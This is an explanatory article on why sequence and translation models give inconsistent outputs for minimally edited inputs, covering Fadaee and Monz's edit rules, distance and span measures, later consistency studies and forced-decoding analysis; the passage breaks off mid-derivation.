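# Why sequence models treat nearly identical inputs differently, and what attention and hidden states can show about it

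## What output volatility is, and how an encoder-decoder produces its output

Sequence models turn one sequence of symbols into another, for example a German sentence into an English one. A very small change to the input can alter parts of the output that have nothing to do with the change, and researchers on machine translation call this behaviour volatility. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, illustrate it with the sentence "Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden" ("I am relieved and humble"). The adverb "sehr" ("very") fits in two places, before "erleichtert" and before "bescheiden". That gives four sentences, all of them grammatical and free of rare words, and a translation model produced the following:

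| German input | English output |
|---|---|
| Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden. | I am easier and modest. |
| Ich bin erleichtert und sehr bescheiden. | I am relieved and very modest. |
| Ich bin sehr erleichtert und bescheiden. | I am very much easier and modest. |
| Ich bin sehr erleichtert und sehr bescheiden. | I am very easy and very modest. |

The second sentence comes from the 2017 test set of WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems on shared tasks. Fadaee and Monz made the other three from it. The model correctly translates "erleichtert" as "relieved" in the original but produces the wrong sense in the other three, although all four sentences are nearly identical. For example, removing "sehr" before "bescheiden" changes the translation to "easier", even though "sehr" has no bearing on "erleichtert". The mistake comes from the verb "erleichtern", which can mean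 either to relieve someone or to make something easier.

The model was a Transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (Fadaee, 2020) reports that it had six encoder layers, six decoder layers and eight attention heads, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The example therefore doesn't show how well current systems translate, but it is still convenient to explain because one can follow the sentence through every part of such a model.

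### What counts as volatility

Fadaee and Monz call a model volatile if it "displays inconsistent behaviour across similar input sentences during inference", where inference is the use of a model after training. It is more practical to define output volatility slightly more strictly, as inconsistent output on trivially different inputs, beyond what the change in input requires. A minimal pair is an original input and a version of it with one small, controlled edit. The original run is the model's computation on the original input, and the edited run is its computation on the edited one. The expected change is the part of the output difference that follows directly from the edit.

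If the WMT sentence is the original and the edit removes "sehr", the expected change is the loss of "very". The switch from "relieved" to "easier" is volatility. Sometimes the two are harder to distinguish. In the third output, the model wrote "very much easier", but English grammar requires the extra "much" because "very easier" is ungrammatical. Someone who knows the target language has to judge such cases.

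The definition of volatility concerns consistency, so a model can be wrong without being volatile. Fadaee and Monz argue that a system should translate "Mary is 10 years old" and "Mary is 11 years old" very similarly, however accurate the translations are. A model that wrote "easier" in all four sentences above would translate the German badly but consistently. Volatility also doesn't always affect quality. When Fadaee and Monz changed the book title "97 Orchard" to "101 Orchard" in a longer German sentence, the model's "US" became "United States", and annotators saw no change in quality. When another edit raised the number of senior citizens on a coach from 43 to 45, the translation left out the passengers and described "a 45-year-old coach" instead. For the Transformer, annotators found a change in quality in 19% of the edited sentences.

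Volatility differs from failure on noisy text, though the two are easy to confuse. Belinkov and Bisk (2018), whose work Fadaee and Monz discuss, scrambled the letters inside words, so that "noise" became "iones", and translation quality fell. This is expected of a model trained mostly on clean text. But a lack of noisy training text doesn't explain volatility involving "sehr", a common word in a correct sentence. Lee and colleagues (2018) inserted random words at random positions, and some of the translations were completely unrelated to the input. Such an output is a hallucination under perturbation, the extreme case of volatility, but a random insertion often breaks the input's grammar too, so these experiments fall between volatility and failure on noisy text.

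In an adversarial attack, the attacker searches for the edit that does the most damage, often using the model's own scores. Fadaee and Monz instead applied fixed rules to ordinary test sentences, and they state that they were not trying to fool the models. A successful attack proves only that a bad input exists, while frequent failures on rule-made edits are evidence that ordinary users will run into such failures.

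Some edits should change the output. Adding "nicht" to "Ich arbeite" ("I work") gives "Ich arbeite nicht" ("I do not work"), which takes two more words in English and a different sentence structure. A model that ignored "nicht" would be stable but would translate the sentence incorrectly. Because negation should change the translation, Fadaee and Monz left it out of their tests.

### From the German text to the encoder's states

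An encoder-decoder has two networks, an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output token by token using what the encoder computed. For example, the original run could take "Ich bin erleichtert und sehr bescheiden" as input, and the edited run could take the same sentence without "sehr".

Before encoding, a separate algorithm splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Many of these are subwords, pieces smaller than a word. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted a compression method called byte-pair encoding to split words this way. The algorithm starts from single characters, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in the training text into a new unit, and repeats this a fixed number of times (32,000 for the model of Fadaee and Monz). Frequent words end up whole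 and rare ones in pieces. In a toy example, merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". Since merges never cross a word boundary, adding or removing "sehr" cannot change how the algorithm splits "erleichtert", but a different number or suffix can change the split of the word it belongs to.

The model then looks up each token's 512-number vector in a learned table and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. "Erleichtert" comes directly after "Ich bin" in both sentences, so its input vector is identical in the two runs. The difference between "relieved" and "easier" must come from elsewhere in the sentence.

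It can come in through self-attention, the operation by which the vector at one position takes up information from other positions. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how much weight the first gives to the second. The value is what the second token then contributes. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all tokens at once:

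$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one per row, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, so each token's weights are positive and add up to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With $d_k = 64$, a typical unscaled score would be about 8 in magnitude, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large make the softmax's gradients extremely small.

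The formula also shows what one extra word does to the others. Suppose that in the first layer "erleichtert" gives the weight $a$ to "sehr". The weights must still add up to one, so all the other weights shrink by the factor $1-a$, and the result for "erleichtert" moves from $z$ to

$$z' = (1-a)\,z + a\,v_{\text{sehr}}$$

where $v_{\text{sehr}}$ is the value of "sehr". (This leaves out a smaller effect: "bescheiden" moves by one position, which alters its key and value as well.) For $a = 0.05$ the first term loses only a twentieth of its size. But further layers work on the result, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the difference stays small.

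A layer runs eight of these attention operations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and vectors of length 64, then joins the results and maps them back to length 512. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to their input and rescale the sum. The vector a layer produces for a token position is called a hidden state. After six layers, the hidden state for "erleichtert" depends on the entire sentence. The last layer's hidden states are the only information the decoder receives about the German text.

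### From the encoder's states to English words

Suppose the decoder has written "I am" and must produce the next token. Each of its layers first applies self-attention to the output so far. During training the full translation is present, so the layer sets the attention scores of later positions to minus infinity. This gives them zero weight and stops the model from copying the tokens it should predict.

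Cross-attention comes next and links the two networks. It uses the same formula, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder's last layer. The layer compares a query computed from "I am" with a key for every German token, then takes a weighted mix of the corresponding values. The edited run has one fewer key, and all the remaining keys may be different. Even if "erleichtert" received exactly the same weight in both runs, its value vector could still differ. A feed-forward network completes the layer, as in the encoder.

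After the sixth layer, a final matrix turns the decoder's hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The gap between the two highest logits is the logit margin. Suppose "relieved" leads "easier" by 0.1 and every other token has a negligible probability. The two probabilities are then 52.5% and 47.5%, and a shift of just over 0.1 toward "easier" is enough to reverse their order. If the margin were 5, the same shift would not change the text.

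The model still needs a rule for picking tokens. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial translations, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest total log-probability, usually corrected for length. Vaswani and colleagues kept four candidates at a time, and Fadaee and Monz kept five. Both outputs in the "sehr" pair begin with "I am", so under greedy search the two runs would have to choose different third words. Under beam search, "relieved" could score highest at that point in both runs and still be missing from one final output, because the continuation "and modest" scores differently from "and very modest". Neither method is random, so a difference between the two outputs comes from the edit, apart from small numerical differences between computations.

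Each token the decoder chooses becomes part of its input for all later steps. During training, the decoder's prefix came from the correct translation, but in use it comes from the decoder's own output, including any errors. Fadaee describes this mismatch, which is usually called exposure bias.

Older encoder-decoders were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time and computed each hidden state from the one before. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a version whose encoder reads the sentence in both directions. For each output word, a small feed-forward network scores each source position, instead of a dot product. The decoder already takes a weighted sum of encoder states, as in cross-attention, but neither the encoder nor the decoder has self-attention, so an edit reaches distant words only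 through the hidden states in between.

### Where a small edit can become a large difference

The path from input to output contains several points at which a trivial edit could grow, and an edit like the removal of "sehr" need not act at only one of them:

- An edit inside a word can change its segmentation, and the encoder then starts from different tokens.
- The hidden state of a word that nobody touched can move, because self-attention mixes the edited word into it.
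- Attention weights can shift from one source word to another, in the encoder or between decoder and encoder.
- Two candidate tokens can be so close in score that almost any disturbance decides between them.
- One different token in the output changes the input to every later step, and the rest of the translation may follow it.
- The training data may contain a word mostly in company that favours one translation, so that harmless neighbours come to influence the choice.

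### Encoder-decoders in 2025 and 2026

The encoder-decoder design is now used mainly in dedicated translation models. Meta's No Language Left Behind (NLLB) is an encoder-decoder for 200 languages. Its successor, described in *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), includes both an encoder-decoder that translates from about 1,600 languages into 250 and a family of decoder-only models. The new encoder-decoder's encoder is itself derived from a decoder-only language model, LLaMA 3. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library also selects encoder-decoder models by default for translation and summarisation, according to *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026). Encoder-decoders are also established in speech recognition, where the input is audio instead of text. *Relaxed Attention* (2021) describes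 a Transformer of this kind, in which cross-attention connects the decoder to the encoded speech.

A decoder-only model, the type behind most current chat assistants, has no separate encoder. The source sentence and the translation form one long sequence, and self-attention carries information from one to the other. Much of machine translation has moved to these models. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled their *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "The LLM Era is Here but ...", where LLM means large language model. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) says that both designs achieve strong results, and attributes the growing preference for decoder-only models to their scalability, their generalisation across languages and how easily they can be adapted through instructions.

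*Mitrasamgraha* (2026) reports that two decoder-only models with 8 and 9 billion parameters clearly beat NLLB and two other encoder-decoders on classical Sanskrit. The encoder-decoders often produced nonsense without further training. However, the NLLB versions had at most 3.3 billion parameters, so the models differed in more than architecture. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) revisits the older encoder-decoder design as a basis for large language models.

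Monz's group in Amsterdam has also switched to language models. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models sample a series of candidate translations and then judge them in pairs. Sampling can produce different outputs from the same input, so anyone testing such a system for volatility has to control for that first.

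Like an encoder-decoder, a decoder-only model has hidden states, logits, near-ties and a dependence on earlier output, and one can compare them across a minimal pair in the same way. It has no separate cross-attention weights, so for each output token, attention divides one total weight among the source sentence, the instructions in the prompt and the translation so far.

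## Building minimal pairs and measuring how far the outputs differ

Estimating how common volatility is takes thousands of pairs, not one striking example like the "sehr" sentences. Anyone who wrote the pairs by hand would be tempted to pick ones that look likely to fail. Fadaee and Monz instead applied fixed rules to every sentence in the WMT test sets from 2013 to 2018 and obtained 10,000 edited sentences.

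### Rules for small edits

| Rule | Example | Expected change in the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a frequent adverb | Rome [now] has a Martin Luther Square | One word disappears |
| Raise a number by 1 to 5 | I landed 30 → 31 years ago | The number |
| Insert a likely word | she is [also] the only person | One word appears |
| Change the gender | He → She received considerable appreciation | The pronoun and words that agree with it |

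For deletions, Fadaee and Monz listed the 50 most frequent English adverbs with their German translations. They removed a listed adverb from a sentence only if the human translation contained its German counterpart, which they also removed. They changed numbers in both the sentence and its translation too, so every edited input still had a matching reference translation.

Insertion is riskier because a random word in a random place usually breaks the grammar. The rule therefore looks at the two words before a gap and the two words after it, and asks which word normally stands between them. Fadaee defines the probability of a word $w$ in the gap as

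$$P(w \mid l_1 l_2,\, r_1 r_2) = \frac{C(l_1 l_2\, w\, r_1 r_2)}{\sum_{v} C(l_1 l_2\, v\, r_1 r_2)}$$

where $l_1 l_2$ and $r_1 r_2$ are the words to the left and right of the gap, $C$ counts how often a five-word sequence occurs in the WMT data, and the sum runs over all words $v$ that ever fill the gap. Take the gap in "she is … the only". If the data had 50 sequences with some word in that gap, and 40 of them had "also", the probability of "also" would be 0.8. The rule inserts the word if its probability is above a preset threshold. A model that stumbles over such a sentence can't be stumbling over an unusual phrase, since the phrase comes from the same data that the counts do.

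The rules aren't perfect. Raising numbers can produce "October 34th", which Fadaee and Monz accept because an impossible date is no harder to translate than a possible one. Deleting an adverb can cause a problem in German, where the verb comes second in a main clause. If the adverb opens the sentence, deleting it can leave the verb first, so the sentence looks like a question. Changing the gender often requires several changes in the output, so the expected change is hardest to pin down for this rule.

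Two models, both trained on the WMT 2017 data for German and English, translated the sentences. One was the six-layer Transformer that produced the "sehr" translations. The other was a recurrent neural network (RNN) with attention and two layers of LSTM units, which have gates that control how much they keep from earlier words. On the 2017 German–English test set, the Transformer scored 32.1 BLEU and the RNN 28.2. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

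### Distance and span

To compare the two outputs of a pair, Fadaee and Monz used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of tokens into another. One can compute it by filling in a table. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ tokens of output $a$ and the first $j$ tokens of output $b$, then

$$D(i,j)=\min\big\{D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \neq b_j]\big\}$$

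where the bracket is 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 if they match. The table starts from $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$, and the distance between the full outputs is in its last cell. The second measure, the span of change, is the gap between the first and the last position at which the outputs differ.

Fadaee gives a short pair on which both are easy to work out. The English input is "Mr Ivanov took up the post in December 2012", and the edit raises the year to 2013:

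| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | Herr | Ivanov | **hat** | den | Beitrag | im | Dezember | **2012** | **übernommen** | . |
| Edited run | Herr | Ivanov | **nahm** | den | Beitrag | im | Dezember | **2013** | **auf** | . |

Counting each word as one token, the outputs differ by three substitutions, so the distance is 3. The changes run from position 3 to position 9, so the span is 6. The new year alone would have given a distance of 1 and a span of 0. The rest is volatility: the model switched to a different verb in a different past tense because the year changed. (Both outputs also translate "post" as "Beitrag", which is the kind of post one writes on a website. That is an error, but a consistent one.)

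Fadaee and Monz counted subwords rather than words. They called a change major if distance and span were both greater than 10, and minor if both were less than 10. Major changes occurred in 18% of the variations for the RNN and 13% for the Transformer. An ideal model would make almost none, because no rule requires changing more than a few tokens.

Number edits allow a further test because changing the number in one sentence produces a whole series of versions. For each series, Fadaee and Monz scored every translation against its reference and took the difference between the best and worst scores, which they call the oscillation. In the Ivanov sentence, the translations for 2013 and 2014 had the same wording and a BLEU score of 43.67, while the translation for 2012 scored 22.78, an oscillation of 20.9 points. The table gives the mean oscillation over all series for BLEU and three other measures.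 METEOR is a more lenient measure of word overlap, TER counts the edits needed to reach the reference relative to its length, and the length ratio compares the translation's length with the reference's.

| Score | Mean oscillation, RNN | Mean oscillation, Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| METEOR | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| TER | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Length ratio | 5.3 | 3.4 |

All of these would be zero for a perfectly consistent model. The two models differ by 3.9 BLEU points on the 2017 test set, which is about as much as one model's score for one sentence moves when only a number changes. This comparison is loose because single-sentence scores are much noisier than test-set scores. In the Ivanov example, BLEU nearly doubles only because the reference also contains "nahm", although "übernehmen" is the more usual German verb for taking up a post.

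### What annotators found, and what the measures miss

Fadaee and Monz also had eight PhD students judge 400 randomly selected items, each containing two inputs and their translations. The students' native languages were English, Dutch and Chinese, and the task did not require them to know German. They first marked how the translations differed, then ranked them by quality using the source sentences and reference translations.

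They classed 71% of the changes in the RNN's translations and 68% of those in the Transformer's as expected. Most of the unexpected changes were paraphrases or added or dropped words. Others were reorderings and changes of word form, such as a different tense. For example, removing "bereits" ("already") from a German sentence saying that people are already on the lookout for a park bench changed the translation from "We are already looking for" to the command "Look for". Translation quality changed in 26% of the variations for the RNN and 19% for the Transformer. This gap may not reflect a real difference between the two designs. If each model accounted for 200 of the 400 items, seven points would be only about 1.7 standard errors.

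The two percentages count any change in quality as volatility, whether the annotators ranked the edited sentence's translation above or below the original's. This means 19% is not the share of edits that made the translation worse. When changing a number alters the quality, the edited sentence may well get the better translation, because 43 is no more natural a number than 45.

One weakness of distance and span is that both can be much larger for a harmless rewrite than for a wrong word sense. The two translations of the "Orchard" sentence, which annotators judged equally good, are eight edits apart, counting words and punctuation marks, and the edits span 27 positions. The changes include a longer name for the US, a moved verb and several missing commas. By the same count, the switch from "relieved" to "easier", which produces the wrong word sense, is two edits with a span of 2, and one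 of those edits is the expected loss of "very".

The thresholds are also conventions. Fadaee and Monz call them empirical and chose them to allow some variation. But a limit of 10 covers most of a 12-subword sentence and only a sixth of a 60-subword one. Two outputs as short as those for Ivanov can't have a span above 9, so the pair could never count as major, even if one translation had nothing to do with the input. Pairs with a long span and a small distance belong to neither class. Dividing the distance by the output length would correct for sentence length, but it wouldn't distinguish paraphrase from error.

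One could replace edit distance with a learned metric such as COMET, a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), which covers Indian languages, reports that COMET scores hardly moved under paraphrases and synonyms, but that the metric had limitations when edits altered structure or meaning. It is safer to use edit distance to find candidate pairs quickly and have a person decide which of them contain an error.

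Fadaee and Monz suspect that the models fail to build the meaning of a sentence systematically from its parts. But they measured only the models' behaviour and did not examine hidden states, attention weights or token probabilities, so their results can't show where in the model the instability arises.

### Consistency in English–Dutch translation

Compositionality is the idea that the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, 2021) tests translation models for it. In its strict, local form, compositionality implies that changing one phrase should not change how the others are translated.

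They trained standard-size Transformers to translate English into Dutch, using about 1 million, 8.6 million or 69 million sentence pairs, with five training runs for each amount. Some test sentences came from simple templates ("The poet criticises the king"), some combined a template with phrases from real text, and some were entirely natural. Their measure is stricter than distance and span because two translations count as consistent only if they are identical apart from the expected change. After a noun swap, for instance, one word may differ, and the Dutch article may switch between "de" and "het".

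One test swapped a noun within a sentence. Another joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed the same. A third replaced British words with American ones, such as "doughnut" with "donut" or "aubergine" with "eggplant", using 20 such pairs.

| Edit | Test sentences | Consistent, 1 million training pairs | Consistent, 69 million |
|---|---|---|---|
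| Subject noun | Template | 73% | 84% |
| Subject noun | Template with real phrases | 63% | 64% |
| One noun in the first of two joined sentences | Template | 81% | 92% |
| One noun in the first of two joined sentences | Natural second sentence | 58% | 72% |
| Whole first sentence | Natural second sentence | 25% | 47% |
| British to American word | Template | 49% | 76% |
| British to American word | Natural | 37% | 63% |

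Even in the models trained on the most data, changing one noun altered the translation of a different, natural sentence in 28% of cases. In the synonym test on natural text, these models translated the two synonyms the same way 85% of the time, but the whole sentence stayed the same only 63% of the time, so much of the difference must lie in words that nobody had edited.

An exact-match rule counts every harmless rewording as a failure, so Dankers and colleagues annotated 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the noun and joined-sentence tests, 40% of the inconsistencies involved an error in one of the two translations. Another 38% were rephrasings of equal quality, 16% reflected real ambiguities in the English, and 6% were formatting differences. As training data increased, the share of errors fell and the share of rephrasings rose. One error translated the "doughnut" or "donut" that a king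 eats as "ezel" (donkey). Dankers and colleagues also looked for reasons for the harmless rephrasings, such as American spelling calling for a different tone, but found no evidence of any.

Perfect consistency would be the wrong goal, however, because a model needs context to translate idioms. Dankers and colleagues also tested 20 English idioms, which a model has to translate as a whole. "By heart" becomes "uit het hoofd" in Dutch, literally "from the head", so a translation containing "hart" is too literal. When ten random words surrounded the idioms, the models translated nearly all of them word for word. In ordinary sentences, they often found the idiomatic translation, so they do use context to choose between the two readings. That sensitivity to context also lets irrelevant words interfere, but a model that avoided the problem by translating every word in isolation would translate badly.

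### Measurements since 2024

These models are small and old. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether newer translation systems behave better. It compares four systems on text with typing errors. OPUS is a family of encoder-decoders, each trained on one language pair. NLLB, tested in its 3.3-billion-parameter version, is also an encoder-decoder. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter decoder-only language model tuned for translation. The fourth system is GPT-3.5, whose architecture OpenAI has not disclosed.

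Peters and Martins put errors into a growing share of the words and fitted a line to the loss in COMET. The slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word contained an error. In a separate experiment, they translated social media posts and manually cleaned versions of the same posts. They then computed BLEU between the two outputs, using the translation of the clean version as the reference. This "faux-BLEU" measures how similar the outputs of a pair are, and identical outputs would score 100. They also estimated how much quality the uncleaned input cost, using a metric that needs no reference. For German to English, they found:

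| System | COMET, clean text | COMET slope, swapped letters | Faux-BLEU, posts | Loss of estimated quality, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (74 million parameters) | 88.2 | −65.8 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| NLLB | 89.3 | −18.2 | 75.8 | 2.7 |
| Tower | 89.6 | −28.5 | 74.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6 | −4.4 | 83.1 | 1.3 |

On clean text, the four models score within 1.5 points of each other. With letters swapped in every word, OPUS loses more than three times as much as NLLB and fifteen times as much as GPT-3.5. The encoder-decoder design can't explain OPUS's fragility, because NLLB has the same design. Size and multilingual training don't explain the difference either, at least on their own. In English-to-French tests, Peters and Martins found that M2M, another multilingual encoder-decoder with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS, while a 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB held up about as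 well as the larger NLLB.

The last two columns matter more for volatility, and they are less encouraging. Tower loses about half as much quality as OPUS on the uncleaned posts, but its outputs for the two versions of a post are no more alike than OPUS's (74.6 against 75.4). NLLB's are only slightly more alike than OPUS's. So the larger systems kept more of their quality but changed their wording about as much. GPT-3.5 was the exception for this language pair, and the results vary somewhat by language. The two versions differ in spelling errors and informal usage, often several to a post, so these figures can't replace the results for clean one-word edits. The systems are also at least two years old.

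For newer models, there are measurements on tasks other than translation. Software engineers call the method metamorphic testing: instead of checking an output against a known correct answer, they check whether the outputs for related inputs stand in the right relation to each other. For a model $f$ and inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, a test has the form

$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{out}}\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

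For example, the two answers should be equal if $x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$, but should differ if the edit adds a negation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, tested 36 such relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. They ran about 560,000 tests, of which 18% failed on average. They checked 937 failures by hand and found that around 60% were real faults, while most of the others resulted from limits of the test method. If the same share of all failures were real, the true failure rate would be about 11%.

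A model can be highly accurate and still answer inconsistently when a question is reworded. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote 350 logic questions in several controlled ways. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 was consistent across all versions of only 86.6% of the questions, and GPT-5.4-mini of 60.3%. The reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4% but did not improve GPT-5.4's overall. Most of the rewrites were more than trivial edits because they changed the logical form, for instance by adding a double negation. Switching to the passive voice, the only purely superficial rewrite among the four main ones, was the easiest for most models.

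Average accuracy can hide such flips, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports that small symbolic edits to reasoning problems changed individual predictions but hardly changed accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was more stable than the smaller open models, though its answers still flipped on a difficult set of law-school admission questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often fail on a question and then succeed on a paraphrase of it, even with random sampling switched off. *The Wording Effect* (2026) suggests that losses are more common than gains. Across eight models and three benchmarks, it reports that accuracy spanned 74.7 percentage points on average under different valid phrasings of the same problems. That range is the distance between extremes, so it is a poor measure of the effect of one ordinary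 rewording.

These percentages aren't comparable to the 13% that Fadaee and Monz found, because the edits, tasks and measures all differ. Two different translations can both be right, whereas an answer to a logic question is either the same or not. The 2026 results do show that inconsistency persists in models far stronger than a six-layer Transformer. They don't show how often a current encoder-decoder changes its translation after a clean one-word edit, but anyone working with such a model can measure this by testing it with Fadaee and Monz's rules.

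### Pairs that are usable for internal analysis

In ordinary software, a failed test leads the programmer to a particular place in the code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failed pair doesn't do this for a language model, where the cause may lie among billions of parameters. Finding the cause means comparing the model's internal computations on the two inputs, and a pair used for this must meet stricter requirements than one used only to count failures.

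The inputs in a pair should differ by exactly one edit, because with several edits it is unclear which one changed the output. Automatic rewriting makes this harder to ensure, since a language model asked to replace one word may also change others. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) had this problem with edited translations. People checked the pairs, and the final set included only those that clearly contained the intended change and no other.

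Where possible, both inputs should also have the same number of subwords. Their hidden states then line up position by position, and any difference at an unedited word comes from the edit, not from a shift in position. It is therefore better to replace a word than to insert or delete one. Instead of deleting "sehr", for example, one can swap it for another adverb that is a single token. Numbers are convenient, but going from 97 to 101 adds a digit and may add a token. Typing errors are the worst choice because they tend to split words into more subwords. When Peters and Martins replaced a letter in every English word with its neighbour on the keyboard, the average number of subwords per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 in an OPUS model and from 1.40 to 2.20 in NLLB. If the lengths have to differ, one must match the states by word.

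Writing down the expected change before looking at the outputs also helps. This is the new number if the edit changes a number, or the missing word plus whatever the target grammar requires, such as a different word order, if the edit deletes an adverb. The analysis has to explain any remaining differences, and a person should judge whether they are errors or paraphrases. The decoding also has to be repeatable. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes the randomness from the choice of tokens, and fixed the random seed. Running the original input twice is an easy way to check that identical inputs produce identical outputs.

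Each volatile pair needs control pairs, which have the same kind of edit but a stable output. Every edit changes some hidden states and attention weights, even if the rest of the translation stays the same. A large shift in a layer is therefore informative only if it is larger than the shift in the controls or different in kind. The Ivanov sentence provides both kinds of pair, since changing 2012 to 2013 changes the verb in the translation, while changing 2013 to 2014 changes only the year. Both edits are the same size and at the same position. Whether a pair is volatile or stable depends on the model, so researchers have to sort the pairs again for each model.

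## Finding the step at which the two outputs part

The outputs of a volatile pair usually differ in several places, but not every difference needs its own explanation. In the Ivanov pair, apart from the year, "hat" became "nahm" and "übernommen" became "auf". The second change follows from the first, because a sentence with "hat" needs a participle at the end and one with "nahm" needs the second half of the split verb "aufnehmen". Only the choice of the third word is left to explain.

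The first divergence step is the first output position at which the two runs produce different tokens, here the seventh word. Both decoders have generated the same text before this step, so the runs differ only in the edited input. At the eighth word, the decoders also have different prefixes, so a difference in their hidden states or attention weights could come from the changed year, the word "nahm", or both.

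In the "sehr" pair, the first divergence also comes at the third word, and the expected loss of "very" comes two words later. In other pairs, the expected change is harder to separate from the volatile one. In the coach example, both translations that Fadaee and Monz report begin with "In the event of an accident involving a". The original run continues with "coach" and the edited run with "45". The edit requires a 45 somewhere, but not there, so both changes fall on the same token. If a sentence opens with the edited number, the first divergence is just that number, and one has to look for the first difference that the expected change doesn't explain.

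### Giving both decoders the same prefix

Forced decoding means feeding the decoder a fixed output prefix instead of its own choices. Write $z(x,p)$ for the logits that the model computes from an input $x$ and a prefix $p$. The original run has input $x$ and prefix $p$, and the edited run has $x'$ and $p'$. At any step after the divergence, the difference between the logits splits into two parts:

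$$z(x',p')-z(x,p)=\big[z(x',p)-z(x,p)\big]+\big[z(x',p')-z(x',p)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the edit with the earlier output held fixed, and the second is the effect of the earlier choice. Computing them takes one extra run that combines the edited input with the original run's prefix.

For the Ivanov pair, one would give the model the 2013 sentence, force its output to begin with "Herr Ivanov hat", and let it continue freely. If it continues with "den Beitrag im Dezember 2013 übernommen", all the volatility came from the choice of the third word. If it continues differently, the edit also affects later parts of the sentence. The reverse test forces "Herr Ivanov nahm" on the 2012 sentence. The shares attributed to the edit and the prefix can differ somewhat between the two tests, so it is worth running both.

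The forced prefix has to allow for the expected difference between the two outputs. If the German sentence lacks "sehr", forcing "I am relieved and very" would give the decoder a word that its input doesn't support, and the next word it produces would be hard to interpret. For that sentence, one can force "I am relieved and" and leave "very" out of the prefix at later steps.

Software can process a whole forced prefix in one pass, while ordinary decoding adds one token at a time. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic but can give slightly different results on a real processor. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) optimises a compressed input until a language model reproduces a given text. Even when every token was correct under forced decoding, ordinary greedy decoding reproduced only about 68–70% of the text, because the optimisation had stopped as soon as the correct token had any lead at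 all. Requiring a lead of more than 1.0 fixed this for nearly every model. For minimal pairs, the safest solution is to run forced decoding token by token as well.

Two computations can differ while still producing identical tokens. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), altering one internal component of Qwen3-4B, a decoder-only model, changed its answer from 17 to 15. Both answers start with the digit 1, so the first token didn't reveal the change. At the second digit, the lead of 7 over 5 fell from 0.39 to −0.03. This is a single prompt, selected because its answer switched, but it shows that a difference can begin before the first divergence step, so the logits at the earlier, shared steps are worth recording too.

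### When one token overtakes another

Let $a$ be the token that the original run chooses at the first divergence step, and $b$ the one that the edited run chooses. In the original run, $a$ leads by $m=z_a-z_b$. If $b$ is the runner-up, this lead is the logit margin. The edit changes the two logits by $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$, so $b$ overtakes $a$ if

$$z_b+\Delta_b>z_a+\Delta_a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Delta_b-\Delta_a>m$$

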